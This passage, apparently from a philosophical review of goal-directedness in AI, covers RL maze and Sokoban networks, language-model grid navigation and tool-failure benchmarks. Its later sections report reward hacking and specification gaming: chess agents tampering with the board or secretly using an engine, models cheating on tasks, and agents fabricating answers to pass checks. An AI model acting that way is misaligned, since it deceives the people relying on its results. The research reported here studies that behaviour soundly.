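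In their experiments, ordinary training produced the wrong goal in two of three maze games until about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. In the third, 1 per cent was enough. They also tried a method that looks for levels with high "regret" and trains on those more often. Regret is high when the network scores far below what it could have scored. A network that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese has moved, so the method tends to find the levels that distinguish the goals. It usually helped, but one version did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests because it estimated regret badly.

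Langosco and colleagues had already used a game of this kind. A network earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the network still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. A system that collected keys only as a means to open chests would have stopped when it had enough. The network acted more like a rat that keeps pressing a lever after the food has lost its value.

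### Choosing between unfamiliar objects

These networks might simply behave erratically once their surroundings change. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 agents, each trained to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. Some then had further training with a second object. The agents could move in only four directions. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 trials for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

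If an agent has consistent preferences, it should be possible to give every object a score such that

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

For example, if three objects have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose the first over the second 73 per cent of the time and over the third 88 per cent of the time. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would prefer in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73 per cent of the time, although the agents had never had to choose between objects like these in training.

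Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in an earlier maze experiment, where a network that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. So it's hard to predict which feature a network will pursue. The order of training also mattered, since agents still favoured features of the first object after they had learned to find the second.

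An agent with four moves can therefore have a stable ranking of many outcomes. It may not choose its moves by thinking ahead, though, because an agent that is attracted to whatever looks most like the object it learned to find could also have such a ranking.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can trap a box in a corner and make the level impossible to finish. A type of network called a DRC plays it well, choosing from four possible moves at each step. It is not given the rules or a search procedure, but it has a memory that carries over from one move to the next, and it processes the board several times before each move.

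Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in such a network. They trained probes, simple formulas that read specific information from a network's internal numbers. For each square of the board, one probe predicted which way the network would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it. Both were far more accurate than similar probes given only the board. The predicted directions tended to form routes from boxes to targets, often early in a level.

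The routes also changed before the network acted on them. In one level, it first planned to push a box up through a short corridor, but it couldn't have got underneath the box to do so. Over the next few steps, the plan switched to a longer route that avoided the corridor.

To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues altered them in levels where the player could take a short route or a long one. The network normally chose the short route, so they changed its internal numbers to represent never stepping on that route and setting off along the long one. The network then took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of trials, depending on which of its three layers they changed. When they altered the planned route for a box instead, the network followed the new plan in 56 to 81 per cent of trials. Random changes of similar size worked much less often, in about 30 per cent of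 trials for the player's route and 4 to 32 per cent for the box's.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, made similar changes on harder levels. The network seemed to resist changes that would have left a box permanently stuck. If they forced a poor plan on it and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. This is persistence in Nagel's sense, although the disturbance was inside the system.

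They also gave the network extra time by showing it the same board repeatedly before letting it move. Six of these thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. In levels it could solve only with the extra time, it otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. Without added thinking steps, the network sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though it lost points for every step. Its plans improved faster than usual during these walks, and six thinking steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. The network was apparently walking in circles to gain time, much as rats pause at an unfamiliar junction.

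### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how the network plans. Its memory consists of 96 grids of numbers laid over the board, and 59 of them store routes. In a grid for "right", for example, a high number on a square means that a box or the player should move right from there. Stopping these 59 grids from carrying information over from the previous step reduced the success rate by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent.

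The network builds routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. The weights that extend a route encode where each move leads, so the network has learned part of a model of the game. Walls produce negative numbers. When a route runs into a wall, these numbers spread back along the route and erase it, so that another route can replace it. If two routes for a box both work, the stronger one suppresses the other.

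In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network doesn't compare plans by their value. The later results show a crude comparison. The numbers don't represent the length of a route, although each step loses points. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that one links up first. Taufeeque and colleagues still conclude that the network is a real example of a "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that has learned to pursue a goal by its own internal reasoning. That seems fair, since the network chooses a push because of where it leads and drops a route that doesn't reach a target. It does this means-end reasoning with four moves and a single kind of outcome.

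### Detours and tools in a simulated arena

Sokoban levels all present the same kind of problem. The Animal-AI environment offers more variety by turning tests from animal research into a computer game. The player can only turn and move forwards or backwards. It searches for balls that represent food in an arena with walls, transparent barriers and objects it can push.

In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 artificial agents on these tests. The children and the agents did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children were significantly better at detours and at finding food that had gone out of sight. Both groups did poorly when they needed a tool. The best of these agents came from a 2019 competition, so the results are a poor guide to newer systems. The children had the same few controls as the agents, so the number of possible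 actions can't explain why the children were better at detours. As with Köhler's hens, an agent that failed a detour may still have been trying to reach the food.

### Is a frozen network an agent?

A trained network is generally not an agent under the causal definition of Kenton and colleagues. Its weights are frozen after training, so it would not adapt to a change in the effects of its actions unless it were retrained.

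The Sokoban network seems to be a counterexample. Bush and colleagues show cases in which a wall appears partway through a level and blocks the obvious route for a box. A push that used to move the box no longer does, and the network forms a new plan without any change to its weights.

Kenton and colleagues could reply that the policy hasn't changed, because a board with an extra wall is another situation that the same rule covers. This is correct, but then whether the network is an agent depends on what we treat as part of the rule and what we treat as information given to it. They accept people as agents because people adapt when told that their actions will have new consequences. But a person who hears that a road is closed has also received new information, and may choose another route by the same rule as before.

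A harder test would change something the board doesn't show. Suppose we swap the controls, so that "left" moves the player right. The Sokoban network's knowledge of where each move leads is in its frozen weights, so it would probably keep making plans that its moves didn't carry out, much as Hershberger's chicks kept chasing their food away. The CoinRun network would be even worse off, because it has no memory and sees only the current picture, so it couldn't learn from its last few moves that the controls had changed.

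But a network with a memory could pass this test. Suppose we train one on levels that shuffle the controls at the start. To score well, it would have to try a few moves, remember what each one did and then solve the level. Once it had learned to do this, it could adapt to a new shuffle even with its weights frozen. It would then meet the definition for changes of that kind. Kenton and colleagues allow for such cases, since they say only that trained networks are generally not agents.

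So planning within a level is a partial reply to their verdict, and learning within a level is a fuller one. Their verdict still seems right for the CoinRun network. If so, the network is like Bennett's "behaviorally frozen" animals, whose behaviour he would still have explained by their goals.

### What a wide range of goals requires

The networks so far learned from only one kind of result. *General agents contain world models* is about systems that can pursue many different goals on request. Its main theorem is that if an agent succeeds nearly as often as possible at goals with up to n steps, anyone who can observe how it acts on different goals can work out approximately what each of its actions leads to. The agent's policy must therefore contain a predictive model of its environment.

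The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Imagine a robot with a button that opens a door 70 per cent of the time, and suppose we don't know this figure. We give the robot a goal that it can reach in either of two ways. It must press the button ten times, having first committed itself either to the door opening at most r times or to its opening more than r times. We then raise r step by step:

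- **When r is 6**, the door will open more than six times with probability 0.65, so a good agent bets on that.
- **When r is 7**, the door will open at most seven times with probability 0.62, so it switches to the other bet.

The robot's choices switch at seven out of ten, and from this alone we can infer that the button works about 70 per cent of the time.

If P is the true probability of some result and P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

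|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For a result with a probability of one half, a perfect agent that can handle goals of 51 steps gives an estimate within 0.1 of the truth. An agent that succeeds only a quarter as often as the best possible one gives the same guarantee if it can handle 201 steps. The length of the goals can therefore make up for a lot of failure.

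In a simulated world with 20 states and five actions, the average error fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals. This held even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

The theorem requires only two possible actions, but the agent must have goals with more than one step, because a second theorem shows that an agent can be perfect at reaching immediate goals without containing any such model. The mouse in the row of three squares, for instance, only has to know which move is more likely to get it to the cheese, not how likely each move is to succeed.

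This gives the scope view some support, but for a range of goals, not a range of actions. Even the range of goals can be narrow, in the sense that it involves very few outcomes. The robot has many goals, but they all concern one button and one door and differ only in how often the door has to open.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant about its world, and it doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. A giant table listing the best action for every goal and every history would contain a model in the theorem's sense, because its choices would reveal the same probabilities. It would also respond correctly if given a different goal from its list. But if the button stopped working, the table would still list pressing it as the best action, just as the table-based noughts-and-crosses program keeps making lines of three after the rules change. *General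 agents contain world models* concludes that adapting to a changed environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

The theorem doesn't cover the Sokoban network, which doesn't take a goal as an input and has learned only to put boxes on targets. Yet the network contains part of a model of its world and uses it to plan. A wide range of multi-step goals guarantees that a system has information about what its actions lead to, but one difficult goal can be enough to make it learn some of that information.

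## A language model finding its way through a grid

A language model is a program trained to continue text. It produces one token at a time, each a word or part of a word, and it can write almost anything. If we counted each possible output as an action, it would have far more actions than a dog or a chess engine. But text does nothing by itself, so what a language model can bring about depends on what people connect it to.

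In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, on mazes. They drew each grid in text, with A for the model's position, G for the goal and # for a wall, and told the model to get from A to G in as few steps as possible. The model could reason in writing first, but then had to answer UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT, the only words that had any effect. A program made the move and showed the model the new grid.

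The 300 grids were 7 to 15 squares a side and ranged from open rooms to dense mazes with no loops. The model chose the best available move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent of the time on the largest. It made no mistakes in open rooms. In the densest mazes it chose correctly 66.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random choice.

Arghal and colleagues then rotated each grid, mirrored it, flipped it along its diagonal or swapped the start and goal squares. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. GPT-OSS-20B headed for the G wherever it was. The swap is the most informative test of this, because a system that had only learned to head for a certain place would have failed it, as Langosco and colleagues' network did when they moved the cheese.

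The model did much worse when it couldn't see the whole grid. In a preliminary version, fog hid each square until the model came within three squares of it. Although the prompt included a record of its earlier moves, the model retraced its steps, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. Both models reasoned about the next step but rarely about past ones. An animal at a fence often has to remember which way it has already tried, so the foggy grids are closer to its situation than the fully visible ones.

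### A key with no door

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. The instructions explained that the key opens the door and told the model to go to the key first if a door was in the way. The model reached the goal in every run, and 98.7 per cent of its moves were the best available. This is good evidence that it can carry out a two-stage plan, but not that it can discover one without being told.

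Arghal and colleagues also removed the door and left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent. When it didn't make the best available move, it moved towards the key 75 per cent of the time. A third kind of grid had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one, and the model picked up that key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same grids without a key. With about a hundred pairs of runs, this difference could easily be due to chance.

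Removing the door is something like a consequence test, because picking up the key no longer does anything. A system that picks up the key only to open the door should now ignore it, and the model did so in 83 per cent of runs. Langosco and colleagues' network did worse in the game with keys and chests, going out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

This only partly resembles the experiments on rats. A rat learned that pressing the lever brought food, and later had to discover that food now came without pressing. The model had no such history, because its weights stayed fixed. The grid plainly contained no door, so the model only had to see that the key was irrelevant. It also picked up a key automatically by stepping on its square, so in some runs the key may just have been on a convenient route.

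Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The instructions may also have contributed, since they described at length how keys open doors. An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by replacing the key with a meaningless symbol or leaving out the description.

A stricter consequence test would swap UP and DOWN without telling the model. In the fully visible grids, the prompt contained only the current grid, so the model could not have noticed the swap. It might notice if it had a record of its moves, but the runs in fog suggest that it uses such a record poorly.

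### Reading the model's map

A wrong move may mean that the model isn't pursuing the goal, or that it has misjudged where things are. To distinguish the two, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to work out what was on each square from the model's internal numbers. The probe was right about roughly 70 per cent of squares, while a simpler one was right about less than 40 per cent. It usually marked the true position of the goal, but also several neighbouring squares. When it had to pick one square for the goal, it was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

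Arghal and colleagues then calculated the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the model's own map. The figure was 88.4 per cent in grids with few walls and 37.4 per cent in the densest mazes. They conclude that many of the mistakes come from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is plausible, but an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by luck, since at least one of the four directions has to be best. Also, about 87 per cent of the model's moves were right on the real grid, compared with 82.5 per cent on the decoded maps. We would expect the opposite if the maps captured what the model was using to navigate. Arghal and colleagues think this may be because they forced the probe to choose a single square for the goal. When they allowed several candidate squares, the maps accounted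 for more moves than the real grid did. But allowing more candidates makes more moves count as right whatever the model is doing.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves. Its prediction of the first move was right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards. Before reasoning, its first five predictions were all right in 7.3 per cent of cases. Random guessing would achieve that about once in a thousand times, but it is a weak baseline because routes often continue in the same direction. The accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75 to 60 per cent after reasoning, so the model seems to have shifted from representing the layout of the grid towards representing its next move.

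There is less evidence that the model uses the map. Bush and colleagues could change their Sokoban network's route by altering its plan in one layer. Arghal and colleagues tried copying in activations from a run where the model's position or goal was different, but in 456 attempts on single layers, the model's move never changed. Copying every layer at once did change the move, but only at the tokens that showed the grid or the tokens just before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed from the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so we learn little from this about whether the model uses the map that the probe found to choose its moves.

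Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods like these are too fragile to establish whether a language model has anything like beliefs or desires. *Interrogating artificial agency* recommends considering both a system's architecture and its behaviour. In the grid study, the behaviour is the stronger evidence because the model's success after the goal moved doesn't depend on how anyone interprets its internal numbers.

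### Does a model use what it can do?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate ability from effort without looking inside the model. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Unlike MacDermott and colleagues' score, theirs allows for limited abilities, such as the mouse's unreliable sense of smell:

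GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_πc] − E[R_π₀]).

Here E[R_π] is the model's average result, E[R_π₀] is the average result of acting at random, and max E[R_πc] is the best average result possible with the model's capabilities, c.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, whose heights are random between 5 and 10 centimetres. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the tallest two make one of 17.5. If the model measures the blocks well enough to average 17 centimetres, but its towers average 16.5, it scores (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75.

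Everitt and colleagues used four tasks with three to five blocks:

- **Information gathering:** measure the blocks, with some random error each time, and build the tallest possible tower of two.
- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, work out how to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** build those two towers as well, while the program replaces one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserts irrelevant text from Wikipedia.
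- **Combined:** measure the blocks, then plan and build the two towers.

They tested each ability separately, for instance by asking a model only for the height of one block. They then simulated how well a model with the same abilities would do if it used them fully.

The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and ran in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to full use of their abilities, but most models fell short, especially at gathering information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when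 they also had to choose the arrangement, so they scored lower on use of their abilities.

Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so the ranking is out of date. But the models came in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of persistence, in which a tower collapsed partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up.

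Everitt and colleagues also ran something close to a value test. They told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its performance and discouragement worsened it, but even when encouraged it did much less well than it could have. The model may, however, have taken the discouraging remark as permission to be careless, without valuing the tower any less. A clearer test would be to tell the model halfway through that the aim was now to build the shortest tower, and see whether it chose different blocks.

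A low score may also mean that a model is pursuing something else. Everitt and colleagues measure only how fully it pursues the goal in the prompt, and they note that developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or finish promptly. A model that measures each block only once, for example, could be trying to save time.

### One route, several possible goals

Rajcic and Søgaard, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that accounting for capabilities could avoid some of the odd results of other measures. But they deny that any measure of goal-directedness can be objective, partly because we can describe a goal in more or less detail. If a tennis player wins quickly, the goal may have been to win, or to win in under an hour. Similarly, the model in the grid might be trying to reach G, to reach it in the fewest steps, or to give whatever answer its instructions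 call for.

Experiments can distinguish between some of these descriptions. A model whose only goal was to reach G would have no reason to prefer a short route, so the high proportion of best moves on small grids favours the second description over the first. No set of experiments will rule out every more detailed description, but the same is true for a rat pressing a lever for food.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that we can find goals by looking inside a system. Two systems can pursue the same goal by completely different mechanisms, and a mouse can search for cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow. To illustrate the first problem, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained another program to identify a network's task from its weights, but the program did no better than chance.

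This is evidence against a goal detector that would work on any network. It is weaker evidence against Arghal and colleagues, who trained their probes on a single model. They also applied the probes to the numbers the model computes during a task, rather than to its weights, and used them to detect positions and moves rather than a goal as such.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model of an agent fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They don't reject such measurements altogether. They recommend running systems in simulated environments and watching for features such as persistence. Experimenters can do this without first agreeing on what a goal is.

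### Tomasello's thermostat

In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), the psychologist Michael Tomasello suggests that people who want more human-like AI could learn from the increasingly complex kinds of agent that evolved on the way to humans. In *Agency and Intentionality*, from the same year, he describes agency in terms of organisms that work as feedback control systems. They pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the current situation and then monitor whether their behaviour is effective.

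According to *Goal-Directed Agency*, an online summary of his argument in the You On AI Field Guide, he considers a thermostat a simple goal-directed agent because it compares the temperature with a target and acts to reduce the difference. On this view, a language model responds to prompts but pursues no goals, however sophisticated its answers are.

If this is right, the ambitious scope view is wrong, because a device with two actions has a goal and a system that can write almost anything has none. But a feedback loop doesn't guarantee flexibility, because the thermostat has one and fails the consequence test.

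A language model can also be part of a feedback loop. In the grid, the model receives its position, makes a move and receives the result, whereas a chatbot answering a single question may never get information about what happened next. According to You On AI Field Guide, Tomasello allows that an AI system able to perceive and act in a virtual environment might be goal-directed. A maze drawn in text seems to be such an environment.

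A separate program completes this loop, but someone had to connect the thermostat's sensor to its switch too. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts language models with brains, which are built for controlling behaviour and make predictions as a by-product. Developers first train language models to predict text, then adapt them for control by adding tools and other software. This creates a bottleneck between the model and the software around it. In the grid, only one move passes through that bottleneck each turn. This may limit how well the model can act, but it doesn't rule out a goal.

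*The Embodied Hijack* distinguishes several kinds of agency. It credits today's chatbots with goal-directed problem-solving but not with biological agency, which requires a system to maintain itself. Thermostats don't maintain themselves either, so this distinction is no reason to rank them above language models.

### Whose goal is it?

The people who wrote the prompt set the goal of reaching G. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, hold that language models don't generate their own norms or goals. That is a reason to deny that they are autonomous, but, as with the chess engine, a system can have a goal that came from outside it. If a friend sends you out for milk, you have the goal of buying milk. Anyone who credits a thermostat with a goal has to accept that the goal came from the person who set the dial.

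It is harder to tell whether the model is pursuing G itself or only following instructions. If it is following instructions, reaching G is only a means, as the mouse's position was only a means to cheese. To test this, an experimenter could change the instruction to a different square halfway through a run. If the model switched at once, that would suggest it had pursued G only because it was instructed to. People often switch like this when a manager changes the plan, and we don't conclude that they had no goal before.

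The goal also lasts only as long as the prompt, whereas a rat that likes sugar solution will probably still like it tomorrow. Another prompt could send GPT-OSS-20B to the opposite corner instead of G. With the same four moves, the model can take on as many goals as there are squares, so the number of goals a system can have doesn't have to match its number of actions.

The attraction to useless keys is different, because nobody asked the model to collect them. If it comes from training, as Arghal and colleagues suspect, it could reappear under many prompts. That makes it a better candidate than G for something the model wants on its own account, but it might be just an association. A new-means test, such as putting a wall between the model and a useless key, would help distinguish the two. A model that wanted the key should sometimes go round the wall to get it, whereas one that was merely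 drawn towards it might do so much less.

### Text that nothing acts on

GPT-OSS-20B can write any message, but the program can turn only four into moves on the grid. This is the reverse of the telegraph key. The model's breadth in this experiment is therefore the set of squares it can reach, however many sentences it can write.

The reasoning that the model writes before its answer doesn't move anything on the grid, but it can affect the result because the model takes it into account when choosing a move. It is a bit like the Sokoban network's walks in circles, which gave the network time to improve its plan. Such reasoning seems to be part of choosing an action rather than a further outcome that the model can bring about.

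In a conversation, text can have much wider effects because people may act on it. A recipe can lead to dinner, but it has no effect if nobody reads it, so the breadth of a model's actions depends partly on its readers. If having a goal required breadth, GPT-OSS-20B could gain a goal when somebody started reading its answers and lose it when they stopped, even though it would go through the maze in the same way throughout. It makes more sense to say that the reader changes how much the model can influence. Software that runs the model's text as computer commands can increase that influence much further, without a person having to act on each answer.

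## Language-model agents with access to a computer

In the grid, a program accepted four words from the language model and ignored everything else it wrote. Developers can replace that program with one that runs the model's text as commands on a computer. The model still only writes text, but it can now create files, search the web or start other programs.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, calls this arrangement the agent loop and describes it as the core of Codex, OpenAI's software agent. In outline, such a loop has four steps:

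1. Someone gives the model a task, such as finding out why a program crashes.
2. The model writes a command, for example one that lists the program's files.
3. The software around the model runs the command and adds the output to the text that the model reads.
4. The model uses the output to write its next command, and continues until it writes a final answer instead.

The third step gives an agent a chance to pass the consequence test even though its weights are frozen. If a command stops doing what it used to do, the evidence may appear in the text the model reads next.

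A language-model agent with access to a computer may have only one labelled action, "run this command". Like pressing a telegraph key, that one action can bring about many outcomes, so the agent's range of possible outcomes depends on what the computer can do and what it is connected to.

Designers often also give an agent more specific tools, with a description of what each one does. An agent that looks up the weather with a weather tool is following that description. Köhler never told the chimpanzee Sultan what a stick was for, so an agent's tool use resembles the animal tests only when the agent finds the use for itself. Even then, the model's training data may describe that use, and experimenters rarely know a model's training history as well as Epstein knew that of his pigeons.

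### Chess with a command line

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told language-model agents to win a chess game against the engine Stockfish. The agents could run commands as well as play moves, and some of them interfered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 did this in 88 per cent of its runs and never won a normal game. The earlier o1-preview tried it in 36 per cent of 123 runs.

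Those figures come from an August 2025 revision of the paper. A month earlier, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, had reported that o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games and DeepSeek R1 in 8 per cent. They also objected to Palisade's definition of a hack, which included unexpected moves because the agent might be making them to confuse the engine. Such a move may simply be a bad one. But they accepted the result for o3, because rewriting the board is easy to distinguish from playing badly.

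*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried such things only after a hint that normal play would not work.

In a more recent test, Goodhart Labs told GPT-6 Astra that the game would measure its own chess ability and that only a win would score. Astra could find the opponent's engine on the computer if it looked, and the instructions did not explicitly forbid using it. Astra used the engine to choose its moves in 18 of 20 games.

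echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking* describes a repeat of this test with different software around the model, in which only 3 of 10 agents used the engine. One of them announced openly that it would do so, ran 63 searches and won. In another ten games, the experimenter added a 95-word appeal to honesty and integrity that didn't mention chess engines. None of these agents used the engine, and all ten lost.

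The samples are too small to show that the appeal worked. Even if it had made no difference, there was about a one in ten chance that all three agents that used the engine would be in the first batch. The gap between 18 of 20 and 3 of 10 is harder to explain by chance. The two experimenters used the same task but different software and settings, so the rate seems to depend on more than the model.

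Results also vary between models and tasks. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

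### Did the commands create a new goal?

Broersen's argument about fixed search spaces applies to an ordinary chess engine but not to o3, which could consider anything it was able to write. This difference does not by itself show that access to the computer gave o3 a goal that the engine lacked.

The experiment doesn't establish this. Palisade told o3 to win, which could mean, among other things, to win by playing better chess or to end up with a game that counts as won. If the agent can only make legal moves, both goals lead to the same moves, just as heading right and heading for the coin led to the same behavior in CoinRun's training levels. The two goals can lead to different actions once the agent can run commands, as happened in CoinRun when the coin was moved. On this view, o3 already understood the instruction in the second way, and access to commands revealed it.

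But the commands may also have influenced how o3 interpreted the instruction. A person given a chess problem and full access to the computer running it might conclude that the puzzle is really about the computer. If o3 interpreted its task in a similar way, it might not have settled on a meaning for "win" until it learned what it could do.

In both cases, o3 was still pursuing a version of the goal in its prompt. The interference was aimed at the game, so these results give little reason to suspect a goal that was new in a stronger sense and unrelated to chess, such as controlling the computer for its own sake.

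Comparing o3 with Stockfish can't settle the matter, because the two differ in their training, in what they represent and in what they can do. A proper comparison would use one model, with the same opponent, starting position, surrounding software and number of steps, and change one thing at a time:

- **The instruction.** Tell the agent to win by legal moves only. If it stops interfering, it probably took the original instruction to permit interference.
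- **The description of the commands.** Leave the same commands available, but say that they are only for entering moves and keeping notes. If the agent now interferes less, its understanding of the task depends partly on how the experimenter presents its options.
- **The opponent.** Let the agent play someone it can beat. If it interferes only as a means to winning, it should have less reason to do so.
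- **The route.** Block the first kind of interference and see whether the agent looks for another. This would be a new-means test.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides some evidence about the first of these. It studies specification gaming, in which a model scores well by doing something its developers or users didn't intend. In one of the paper's eight settings, an agent with a command line had to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The agent knew that a program would later check whether it had submitted an answer to every task. Some agents made up an answer, such as a summary of an article they had never seen.

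The researchers then told the agents to skip any task they couldn't solve. The rate of made-up answers fell to 7 per cent for Grok and to below 3 per cent for every other model. Many of the agents had apparently thought they had to submit something for every task, and they left some blank once they knew this was acceptable.

Misunderstanding doesn't fully explain this behaviour, however. In another setting, agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. Telling them not to write code for particular test cases had a smaller effect there. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning. The later model in each pair gamed its tasks 32 to 170 per cent more often.

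### When a tool stops working

The chess agents could have kept playing legal moves. In other experiments, the agent's usual means stops working, as when a rat's lever jams.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. One task might require an agent to look up a share price, convert it into euros and email the result. At a chosen step, a tool fails. An open failure produces an error message, while a silent one produces a result in the right format but with the wrong content, such as a negative number of items in stock. The agent can get past a temporary failure by trying again, but if the failure is permanent it has to find another route, or stop if there isn't one, as in a quarter of the tasks.

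The table shows the percentage of tasks that two of the nine models completed successfully, with and without a warning that tools might fail and advice on how to recover:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6, no warning | Claude Sonnet 4.6, warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All tools work** | 77 | 76 | 71 | 69 |
| **Open, temporary failure** | 49 | 76 | 60 | 65 |
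| **Open, permanent failure** | 27 | 40 | 30 | 43 |
| **Silent, temporary failure** | 6 | 28 | 7 | 43 |
| **Silent, permanent failure** | 6 | 25 | 9 | 34 |

An open, permanent failure is the closest of these to a jammed lever. Even with the warning, both models succeeded much less often than when every tool worked. Without a warning, they did worst when the failure was silent, probably because they accepted the wrong result as correct and so had no reason to try another route.

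*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a monitor meant to help agents notice when a tool has returned a bad result. The monitor added a note on what was wrong and which tools the agent could use to recover. Success on ToolMaze rose from 10.9 to 28.1 per cent across four models. Because the note leaves the agent less to work out for itself, this improvement is weaker evidence of flexibility than an unaided recovery would be.

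Two other benchmarks find similar weaknesses. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) tested agents on 15,456 cases and found that even those that did well under normal conditions did much worse when something went wrong, especially with a tool's output. *Bench2Robust* (2026) distinguishes failures that call for trying again, switching tools or giving up. This is useful because an agent that stops when it has no options left is responding to its situation better than one that keeps calling a broken tool.

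The ability to recover from failures also seems partly separate from the ability to do the task. Among the six open-weight models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of nearly 18 percentage points in performance when the tools worked, but less than 5 points in the rate of recovery from failures. This is a small sample, and the benchmark's scores don't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

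Even a perfect score on ToolMaze would not show whether an agent passes the new-means test. ToolMaze supplies and describes the alternative tools, so an agent that switches tools is choosing among options it already knows about, much as Tolman and Honzik's rats did when they turned to the third path.

### Familiar objects with new uses

*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the tests on animals. It asks models to solve household problems with objects made for something else. For example, someone without a knife can open a sealed box with the tip of a key. In each of about 14,000 problems, the model reads a description of the objects in the room and their parts, then has to say which part of which object it would use and how.

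On average, ten models chose the right object 51 per cent of the time, but both the right object and the right part only 19 per cent. The best, Qwen3-32B, scored 62 and 26 per cent on the same two measures. GPT-5.2 scored 52 and 18 per cent, although it was better at explaining how to use the part when it had chosen correctly. Models did better when the unusual use was relatively common, as we would expect if they relied partly on uses they had read about.

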